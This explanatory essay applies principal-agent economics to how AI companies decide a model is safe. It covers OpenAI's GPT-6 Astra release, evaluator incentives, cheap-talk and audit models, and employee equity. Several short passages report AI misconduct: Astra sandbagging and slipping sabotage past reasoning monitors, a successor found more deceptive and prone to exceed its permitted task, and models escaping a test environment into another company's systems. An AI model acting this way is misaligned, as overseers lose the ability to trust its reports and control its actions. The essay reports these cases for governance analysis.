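# Principal-agent problems in AI developers' internal safety decisions

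## Who decides that an AI model is safe enough, and on whose behalf

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Before they decide, their safety staff design safeguards and test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the staff or their employers make a mistake, much of the harm may fall on people who never saw the test results and had no say in the decision.

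Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf somebody else, the agent, decides. Suppose a woman takes her car to a garage before a long drive and asks whether the brakes will hold. She is the principal and the mechanic is her agent. She asks him to look and judge rather than apply a fixed rule, such as replacing any pad thinner than 3 mm, and that freedom to judge is called delegated discretion. He has seen the brake discs and she hasn't, so he knows something relevant that she does not, which is an information asymmetry. If it is late on a Friday, he may only glance at the wheels and tell her he inspected the brakes, because she will never find out. This is moral hazard, an agent's temptation to act in its own interest when nobody can observe its conduct.

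Safety staff at an AI company can have reasons to understate a danger and reasons to overstate it. Similarly, a mechanic who wants to go home might pass worn brakes, while one who earns commission on parts might condemn sound ones. Other drivers also have a stake in the mechanic's decision, but nobody in the garage represents them.

The agents discussed here are people and companies. AI alignment, the question of whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended, is a separate subject.

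### From a test result to a release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example to trace because the company published its conclusions at several points in the process. The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite was already under way in August 2026, so the steps below are those of the April 2025 text.

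The decision starts with tests of whether a model has reached the framework's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each area has a High and a Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Evaluators run automated tests with warning scores set in advance. They try to bring out everything the model can do by testing a version that rarely refuses requests, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. Nobody in the company knows more at this stage than the evaluators, who know how hard they pushed the model and what they had no time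 to try, and who made many of those choices themselves.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A model can get a perfect score because it has seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system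 from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the Critical threshold.

Under the framework, such results go into a written Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. The scores alone don't decide this, since the framework also calls for "holistic judgment". A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The committee's information comes from these two reports and any questions it thinks to ask. It may consult independent experts but doesn't have to. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose further safeguards or a more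 restricted release.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to proceed. The leadership also appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without its participation. The board's separate Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. People higher up have more authority to decide but less first-hand knowledge, so an executive with full formal authority may in practice be ratifying a choice that an evaluator made weeks earlier about which test to run.

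The public was informed last, receiving the model and the fuller safety account, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the same day. OpenAI monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and the *Safety overview* reports that Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Two days before publishing this, OpenAI had listed the monitoring among Astra's safeguards without that qualification. OpenAI also pointed out that the evidence came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra overall broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Outsiders have little way to check any of this. They also can't tell from the three announcements who made which judgments, because OpenAI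 writes "we" throughout and names neither the advisory committee nor the executive who decided.

A later account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches outside customers. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so whoever decides what the group sees has considerable discretion.

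### Three judgements inside one decision

The claim that a model is safe combines three separate judgments: how capable the model is, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether to proceed.

Capability is the closest to an empirical question. A test can show whether Astra breaks out of the browser, but somebody still has to decide how much success in a laboratory counts as success against "many" real systems.

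It is harder to judge whether the safeguards suffice, because the evidence has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, evaluators planted tempting targets around a very hard task. Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the trick requests still got past Astra's own refusals, so stopping them depended on the other layers of safeguards. No test score can determine whether that is good enough. The 2025 framework required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but set no numerical threshold. It did not yet specify safeguards for the Critical level, and required a halt to further development until OpenAI had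 specified them, so OpenAI would write the standard it had to meet.

The decision to release a model depends on values as much as facts. Someone has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of release, and an expert on browser exploits has no special authority on how much danger other people should bear.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond the task it had permission to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Within one month, OpenAI released the first model it had rated Critical,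 because it trusted the safeguards, and held back the next one because of how it behaved. (The 2025 framework counts a model's good behaviour as one of the safeguards.) Someone who knew only which model was released would probably have guessed wrong about the reasons.

### The chain of delegation

The executive who approves a release is one link in a longer chain. In simplified form it looks like this:

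| Link | Agent for | Principal to | What it knows that those above it don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | – | Governments | – |
| Governments | The public | Developers, as far as the law binds them | What developers file or disclose in confidence |
| Shareholders | – | The board | – |
| The board | Shareholders, and in some companies a public mission | The chief executive | What executives report to it |
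| The chief executive | The board | The safety committee | Commercial plans, and the committee's advice |
| The safety committee | The chief executive | Individual evaluators | The full reports, and any disagreement over them |
| An individual evaluator | The safety committee | Usually nobody | How the tests went and what they left out |

Most of those in the chain are both principals and agents. A committee member is a principal when reading a Capabilities Report and an agent when advising the chief executive. Errors can therefore accumulate. If each passes on a slightly more optimistic account than they received, the board may end up badly misinformed even though nobody has lied. The same can happen if each adds a margin of caution.

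The link between governments and developers is unusual because no government hired OpenAI to judge Astra. Governments have delegated the decision mainly by leaving it with the developers who already made it. Some companies have tried to represent the public interest through their boards instead. OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), and the committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. The group thinks the committee faced its most significant test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems.

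A right to halt releases is only as useful as the information behind it, and under the 2025 framework the committee gets its information from the executives it oversees. Anthropic has taken a step towards a separate source. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires risk reports, the company's written assessments of the dangers its models pose, and provides for outside review of them. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers the company proposes.

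### Why the principals at the top disagree

Even a perfectly faithful agent would have difficulty, because the principals at the top of the chain want different things. Shareholders gain when a model goes on sale, because they have paid for enormous amounts of computing power and need revenue to justify the expense. If the model helps someone attack a hospital network, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares.

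Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, widens the gap between their interests and the public's. In an invented example, a company worth $100 billion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose only the value of the company, so the risk costs them about $1 billion on average, well below the $5 billion gain. The expected damage to society as a whole is $10 billion, twice the gain. Releasing the model is therefore in the shareholders' interest but against everyone else's, even if they all have the facts right.

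Safeguards create a smaller conflict of interest between the same parties. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The company pays for that computing, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

The principals' interests do overlap, though. OpenAI had meant to build GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and an assistant that misreports what it has done is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Withholding the model shortly before the company's developer conference was a real sacrifice. But the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model worked well for customers and endangered only third parties, because the principals' interests would then fully diverge.

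Members of the public also have different interests. Some want to use Astra to find holes in their own networks before attackers do, and OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. An evaluator who exaggerates a danger harms these people, and they are no better placed to notice than the people harmed when an evaluator understates one.

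### What makes an external constraint weak

A company's own safety framework cannot resolve such a conflict by itself, because the company can change it. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the company replaced that line of policies with a substantially different version in February 2026. An external constraint is a duty or penalty that the developer cannot waive, because a law, regulator, court or insurer imposes it.

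Such a constraint may have little effect if penalties are small and violations are rarely detected. A $10 million fine that a regulator imposes one time in ten costs a company an average of $1 million per violation, too little to delay a profitable release. Detection is unlikely when there is little inspection, since a regulator who reads only what the developer sends will rarely find what the developer left out.

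Late detection is a problem in itself. OpenAI reserves its framework's main categories for dangers whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. A penalty two years later cannot adequately compensate anyone for such harm, and it can deter the people making the decision only if they expect it to reach them.

Finally, the developer may not need approval at all. It may only have to publish or file a safety policy before going ahead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such policy, serving as both the company's required framework under a Californian law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice. Publication is useful because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its promise, but the company chose the wording of that promise. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but still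 objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. Requiring approval would meet that objection, but the approving official would become one more principal who depends on the evaluators' account of how the tests went.

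## The economics of delegated safety judgement

Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1970s, mostly by modelling insurers, landlords and employers. Their models also apply fairly well to AI companies, with an executive as the principal and an evaluator as the agent.

### Effort that nobody sees

In the simplest case, an agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract for this situation. The principal can't pay for effort directly, so he ties pay to the result. But most people dislike having their income depend on luck, so the best contract is a compromise between motivating the agent and sparing her risk. It falls short of what the principal could achieve by observing her effort. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose effort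 determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With the numbers in the example, he makes half the effort he would make if the owner could observe him.

The principal can do better with other evidence of the agent's effort. Holmstrom proved that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort that the result doesn't. With x as the result, y as the signal and a as the agent's effort, the signal is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y has the form g(x, y) × h(x, a). Effort then appears only in the factor without y, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Otherwise, both sides can gain from a contract that uses the signal, however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use.

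For a model evaluator, the result might be whether the model causes serious harm in its first year. Extra signals include logs of the prompts she tried and what a colleague finds on repeating a few of her tests. These are imperfect, since an evaluator can produce long logs without trying anything difficult, but a long log is still somewhat more likely to come from someone who tried. Records can also protect an evaluator by showing what the company allowed her to test, which would distinguish a careless evaluator from one who had two days and an incomplete model. Similarly, in a second version of the repairman example, the owner can tell whether the failed part was one the repairman looks after, and the best contract pays him more when it wasn't.

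Collecting signals takes resources in practice, and Holmstrom's theorem doesn't measure how valuable a given signal is. He noted that a principal can economise by checking at random or by investigating only after a bad result. If a check reveals the agent's action precisely and the penalty is high enough, even a tiny chance of a check will make her behave. But her wealth limits how large a fine she can pay.

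Monitoring brings no gain if the agent is indifferent to risk, an exception that Harris and Raviv (1979) identified. The principal can then let the agent bear all the consequences of her work, good or bad, and she will take as much care as the principal would want. No evaluator could bear all the consequences of an attack on a hospital network, so this exception is of little use to an AI company.

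### Paying for speed at the expense of care

Once a company keeps records of its evaluators' work, it may want to pay according to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how this can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills in the tests. (In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed her pupils the answers to improve her own performance rating.)

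Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, so for a fixed fee he'll put in a certain number of hours and divide them however the homeowner likes. Any bonus for punctuality removes that willingness, because an hour spent on detail now costs him part of the bonus. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

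Rewarding the safety work that an AI company can measure can make its evaluations worse. Suppose an evaluator is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary. Her manager can count the standard tests she completes, but not her attempts to find dangers that those tests miss. Suppose also that the value of the evaluation is the hours she spends on standard tests multiplied by the hours she spends looking for other dangers. If she splits her time evenly, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. Then the manager offers a bonus for each completed test. She now works 50 hours, all of them on standard tests, and the value falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

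Most real cases are less extreme, since a conscientious evaluator would still spend some time searching. For these cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula in which the best bonus is proportional to B₁ − kB₂. Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour of measurable work, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasurable work, and k is how many hours of unmeasurable work each extra measurable hour displaces. If an hour of standard testing is worth 3, an hour of searching is worth 5, and each extra hour of testing displaces 0.6 hours of searching, the best bonus is zero, even if the manager can count completed tests perfectly. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger. For example, an employer might reasonably reward evaluators for keeping good notes if the notes make it easier to spot odd behaviour.

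Employers can also change the job itself. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from models of pay for performance towards models in which employees have many tasks and firms rely heavily on other tools. One such tool is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could pay one team by the number of standard tests it completes and pay a second team fixed salaries to look for unexpected dangers. Firms can also remove rewards that compete with careful work, such as a bonus for meeting a launch date, but shares in the company are harder to remove and can reward a quick release just as effectively.

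### What a biased evaluator can credibly say

Suppose the evaluator has done careful work and knows how dangerous the model is. She still has to tell the executive, who knows that she would like a slightly less cautious decision than he would. She could tell him everything and he could believe her if they wanted exactly the same thing, but nothing she said would be useful to him if their interests were directly opposed. According to a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the standard model of biased advice grew out of curiosity about the cases in between.

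Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert with a moderate bias can convey only a rough version of what she knows. She in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals which range contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in part of the original proof, so the theorem stands. The easiest case to calculate, also used in lecture notes from Columbia University, assumes that every level of risk is equally likely.

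Let r be the model's true risk, from 0 to 1. The executive wants to set the level of caution equal to r, where 0 means immediate release and 1 means shelving the model. The evaluator wants caution of r − 0.1. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one they wanted, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

An exact number from the evaluator isn't credible. If the executive took her figures at face value, she would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5 to get the level of caution she wanted. If he added 0.1 to her figures to correct for this, she would report 0.4 instead. No such correction would give her a reason to report the true figure.

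Vaguer statements can be credible, though. Suppose she says "low" when the risk is below some cutoff, c, and "high" when it is above. If the executive hears "low", he knows only that the risk is between 0 and c, so he minimises his expected loss by choosing the midpoint, c/2. If he hears "high", he chooses the midpoint between c and 1, (1 + c)/2.

At the cutoff, the evaluator must be indifferent between the two words, or she would use the wrong one for some risks close to it. When r = c, she wants caution of c − 0.1. She is indifferent if this is halfway between the executive's two responses. The halfway point is (1 + 2c)/4, so:

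c − 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4

4c − 0.4 = 1 + 2c

c = 0.7

"Low" therefore covers every risk up to 0.7, and the executive responds with caution of 0.35. He responds to "high" with 0.85. Just below the cutoff, at a risk of 0.69, the evaluator wants caution of 0.59, which is 0.24 away from 0.35 and 0.26 away from 0.85, so she says "low". At a risk of 0.71 the distances are reversed, and she says "high". An executive who hears "low" may therefore use only about half the caution he would have wanted had he known the risk.

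A third message, such as "medium", wouldn't help. Repeating the calculation at each cutoff shows that every range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths of L, L − 0.4 and L − 0.8. These must add up to 1, which makes L about 0.73 and gives the highest range a negative length, so at most two messages can be credible. With two messages and a bias of b, the cutoff is 0.5 + 2b. The cutoff reaches 1 at a bias of 0.25, so at that bias or any larger one, "low" covers every possible risk and conveys no information.

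An evaluator who wants too much caution has the same problem in reverse. If she wants caution of r + 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.3, and she reports "high" for any risk above it. The executive then sets caution at only 0.65, even when the risk is close to 1, because the evaluator would also have reported "high" for a risk of 0.31.

The evaluator's bias also hurts her. With a downward bias of 0.1 and two possible messages, her expected loss is about 0.041. The executive's is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she said nothing. If she could commit to reporting the exact risk, he would always set caution equal to it and her loss would be only 0.01. An evaluator might therefore welcome an audit of her reports, since she would gain more from the executive's trust than she would lose by giving up the chance to mislead him.

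Even two distinct messages aren't guaranteed, because an executive who expects empty reassurance will ignore the evaluator, who then has no reason to choose her words carefully. Cheap-talk models typically have several possible outcomes, and *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposed a condition for choosing among them.

### Formal and real authority

The executive could let the evaluator decide instead of asking her for advice. In the example, she would always set caution 0.1 lower than he wants, and his loss would be 0.01, about a third of his loss when he hears her advice and decides himself. This comparison assumes that too little caution is no worse than too much. If too little can kill people, consistently erring by 0.1 in that direction may be far more harmful than the calculation implies.

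Executives may hand over safety decisions without meaning to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so someone who is uninformed would rather do nothing than choose at random. If the superior finds out, he picks the project he likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior approves whatever she proposes, because overruling her could mean choosing something worse.

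Suppose the projects are different plans for releasing a model, and take some invented figures: the executive has a 20% chance of learning enough to choose for himself, and the evaluator has an 80% chance. The executive then chooses for himself 20% of the time and approves the evaluator's plan 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the remaining 16% of cases, neither knows enough to propose anything. The executive has all the formal authority, but the evaluator's plan goes ahead more than three times as often as his own choice.

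A subordinate has more real authority when her superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the document before getting involved usually have to approve it. A safety committee that first hears about a model when the Capabilities Report arrives, a few days before launch, is in much the same position.

The evaluator may also prefer to keep the executive uninformed. Suppose the plan he would choose if informed gives her, on average, 70% of the benefit of her own favourite, while she has an 80% chance of getting the full benefit if he stays uninformed. She then loses by telling him anything that makes his own investigation easier. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she would share more information if she had the formal right to decide, because he couldn't use it to overrule her.

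Closer supervision has mixed effects. If the executive already knows what misconduct would look like, such as skipping a required test, more checking improves the evaluator's behaviour. But if he wants her to discover dangers that nobody has thought of, frequent interference can discourage her, because she has less reason to spend weeks investigating if he is likely to replace her recommendation with his own. Giving her more authority encourages her to investigate, but she will also make some decisions that he would not have made.

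### When the evaluator and the developers collude

Evaluators usually assess other people's work, and those people may have a lot to gain from a favourable report. Jean Tirole analysed this arrangement in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), in which a supervisor reports to a principal about an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent that the principal could verify if he saw it. She can't forge this evidence, but she can hide it and claim to have found nothing, and the agent may reward her for doing so. The principal can prevent this by offering her more for the evidence than the agent would pay to suppress it.

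Suppose the team that trained a model will earn $2 million in bonuses if the company releases it on time, but an evaluator has a log of the model breaking out of its test environment. The team can't openly pay her to hide the log. It can offer her a good reference or a place on its next project, but such promises are hard to enforce, so assume they are worth at most $600,000 to her. The company would then have to pay her more than $600,000 to hand over the log. If it halved the team's bonuses, and the possible favours shrank in proportion, it would have to pay her only a little over $300,000. Cutting the bonuses may therefore be a cheaper way to get honest reports than rewarding the evaluator.

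A large reward for evidence of danger would also be risky if the evidence were open to interpretation. An evaluator can't easily fake a break-out that a colleague could try to reproduce, but she might present an ambiguous transcript as proof that the model is deceptive to collect the reward.

### Whether to report a danger

An evaluator who owns shares in the company can gain from hiding a problem even if nobody offers her a favour. In an invented example, she finds a dangerous ability, and reporting it would delay a release and reduce the value of her shares by $200,000. If she keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that the ability leads to an incident that investigators trace to her, costing her $1 million in penalties and lost earnings. The expected cost of silence is therefore $20,000, so if she cares only about money, she is $180,000 better off saying nothing.

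Now suppose the company audits some evaluations before release, and an audit that uncovers concealment costs the evaluator $800,000. If p is the probability of an audit, silence costs her $20,000 + p × $800,000. Reporting is the better choice once this exceeds $200,000:

p > ($200,000 − $20,000) / $800,000 = 22.5%

Many evaluators would also feel bad about concealing a danger. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that a speaker's statements can be more informative when lying itself makes her worse off. If concealment would trouble the evaluator as much as losing $60,000, the numerator falls to $120,000 and an audit probability of 15% is enough to make her report. If it would trouble her as much as losing $180,000 or more, she would report without any audits.

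Other changes to the example have larger effects:

| Change to the example | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Concealment troubles her as much as losing $60,000 | 15% |
| The delay costs her $100,000 instead of $200,000 | 10% |
| Auditors notice only half of the concealments they examine | 45% |
| She can pay a penalty of at most $300,000 | 60% |
| She can pay a penalty of at most $150,000 | No probability is high enough |

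Conscience may prevent some forms of concealment better than others. An evaluator who could never write that a model is harmless when she knows it isn't might find it much easier to postpone a revealing test for a week. She would then only have to hide her reason for the delay from the auditors.

The penalty could also encourage over-reporting if auditors can't tell concealment from an honest mistake. A careful evaluator who misses a danger might lose $800,000, so she could protect herself by reporting every doubtful result as serious. The executive would receive more reports, but each would be less informative. This is another reason to keep the records justified by Holmstrom's theorem, since they can show whether an evaluator knew about a danger.

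### Catastrophes and the limits of the models

All of these models need some way to reward or punish the agent. In ordinary work, the principal can eventually judge the agent by results, but catastrophes are so rare that a period without one tells the principal little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if a company's evaluators are careful and 2 in 1,000 if they are careless. An executive who initially thinks the evaluators are equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should raise his estimate that they are careful from 50% to about 50.25%.

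Reputation has the same weakness. A weather forecaster who exaggerates soon loses her audience, because people can compare her forecasts with the weather. But an evaluator may never learn whether her warnings about catastrophe were right. If the company acts on a warning and nothing happens, the precautions may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

After a catastrophe, it may be impossible to penalise anybody adequately. The company may be bankrupt, and the evaluator's savings would be trivial compared with the damage. In the worst cases, there may be no functioning court to hear the claim or nobody left to bring it. In the reporting example, removing the threat of a penalty after an incident raises the necessary audit probability only from 22.5% to 25%, because the audits, which take place before release, were already providing nearly all the deterrence.

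Investigating only after something goes wrong is therefore a poor way to prevent irreversible harm, though in Holmstrom's model it can be a sensible way to save on investigation. What Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation has the same weakness, because the agent acts without prior approval and the principal steps in only if the loss turns out to be large. Smaller incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026, can give a company something to investigate. They are useful warnings to the extent that the same mistakes would also cause larger disasters.

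The models' assumptions about what evaluators want are also crude. Most safety staff presumably don't want to contribute to a catastrophe, however much their shares are worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a fixed wage produces the best result when the agent and the principal have the same objective. Penalties and bonuses designed for a selfish evaluator may therefore be unnecessary for a dedicated one. But a dedicated evaluator who cares more about preventing catastrophe than the executive does has the upward bias described earlier, and the executive will discount her warnings even when they are correct. She can also be sincerely wrong, and rewarding honesty won't fix that.

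Holmstrom assumed that the principal and the agent agree on how likely each outcome is. In most models of this kind, the principal is also assumed to know every action the agent could take. Both assumptions may fail for a new AI model, because evaluators may be looking for abilities that nobody has described, and experts' estimates of the danger may differ by large factors. The 22.5% in the reporting example is only as reliable as the 2% and the dollar amounts used to calculate it.

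Finally, the principal may not want to know the truth. Some reasons for this are fairly innocent. Aghion and Tirole cite work by Jacques Cremer in which an employer who can judge ability more accurately gives employees less reason to work hard to prove themselves. An executive at an AI company may have a more troubling reason, because a written finding of danger can oblige him to delay a release or add expensive safeguards. He is also an agent of the board, and he may own far more shares than the evaluator. If he also decides how often to audit, he can keep the probability of an audit below 22.5% and never have to ask anyone to hide anything. The board could order the audits itself, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

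## What safety staff gain or lose by reporting risk

The hypothetical evaluator in the reporting example stood to lose $200,000 by admitting a danger, but real evaluators may stand to lose far more. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a delayed release lowered the share price by just 1%, the average employee would lose about $440,000. If the evaluator in the example stood to lose that much and were purely selfish, she would report the danger only if the chance of an audit exceeded 52.5%, instead of 22.5%.

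The $232 billion figure is based on share counts that Anthropic had to disclose. The 1% is invented, and the shares haven't traded long enough to show how investors respond when the company holds back a model.

### Equity, vesting and share sales

Anthropic employees' holdings vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that over half the staff hold more than $10 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have even $1 million, but it counts only vested equity, which employees keep if they leave. Both firms used models because Anthropic didn't disclose individual holdings. VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that early employees did best,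 since options granted up to the end of 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents, against a listing price of $83. A tester who joined in 2022 may therefore have much more to lose than a senior colleague who joined in 2026.

Salaries are small by comparison. Anthropic's base pay for staff software engineers ranges from $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, though evaluators' pay may differ.

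Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. Until November, they also vested only if the company went public. If a safety scandal had stopped the listing, staff would have received nothing from those units, so everyone who held them had a reason to want to avoid a scandal before then. It is unknown whether anyone kept silent for that reason. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not, since he called for an industry-wide slowdown two months before the listing, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts.

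The listing replaced that condition with limits on selling. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, many must use trading plans that fix their sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Suppose an evaluator had $10 million in vested shares and sold $1 million on the first day. In December she finds a danger. Reporting it would delay a model and lower the share price by 10%, costing her up to $900,000, depending on how far the price recovers before she can sell. A trading plan stops her from profiting from what she knows, but it can make her sell while the price is low. If she says nothing and the danger becomes known in two years, she may already have sold everything.

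Equity can also encourage honesty, because staff who own shares lose money if a hidden danger turns into a disaster. This incentive is stronger the longer they have to hold their shares, so long vesting periods may make staff more careful about dangers a few years away. Long vesting periods also make it more expensive to resign.

Giving shares to charity doesn't necessarily reduce the conflict of interest. Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company matches the pledge three to one. An employee with $40 million in vested shares who pledges half keeps $20 million and directs $80 million to charity. Suppose she cares as much about the charities as about her own wealth, and the company matches in shares. Then $100 million that matters to her depends on the share price, instead of $40 million, and she may sincerely believe that a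 high price will save lives.

Less information is public about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* reports that OpenAI's hiring materials mention equity and vesting but set out no standard award. It also reports that chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out a flotation in 2026, partly over concerns about AI safety. To sell their shares, staff depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, lists sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, a period in which OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $852 billion. An OpenAI evaluator who expects another sale has a reason to avoid bad news before it.

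Google DeepMind's job listings offer equity too, but DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose value also depends on search and advertising. A delayed model should therefore cost a DeepMind evaluator a smaller share of her wealth. This is an inference from the company's structure, and no comparable pay figures support it.

### Promotion and the wish to stay in the room

Career pressure is harder to document than equity, and most claims about it are inferences. A launch is more visible than a prevented accident because it has a date, revenue and a list of people who worked on it. A manager who promotes people for visible achievements will tend to favour an evaluator who helped a model ship on time over one who delayed it, even if the delay was wise.

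A reputation for being impractical can also hurt safety staff. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, notes that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. The writer considers it healthy to think about costs, but he worries that doing so has made him focus too much on what people with weak influence can achieve, and too little on major changes in how companies handle dangerous AI. If this can happen to an outsider, it could presumably happen to an employee whose manager controls her promotion.

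An employee may also keep quiet because she thinks the company is safer with her in it. Redwood Research describes how staying could make the company safer. Valuable employees can threaten to quit, the company concedes some changes that aren't too burdensome, and the employees know enough to ask for the ones that reduce risk most. But an employee can carry out the threat only once, so it is tempting to save it.

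Suppose an employee's objection to this year's model has a 50% chance of preventing one unit of harm, but would reduce her chance of being heard next year by 20 percentage points. If next year's model could do five units of harm, objecting now prevents 0.5 units of expected harm this year and adds 1 unit next year, so she waits. But if every model is more dangerous than the last, the same calculation favours waiting every year.

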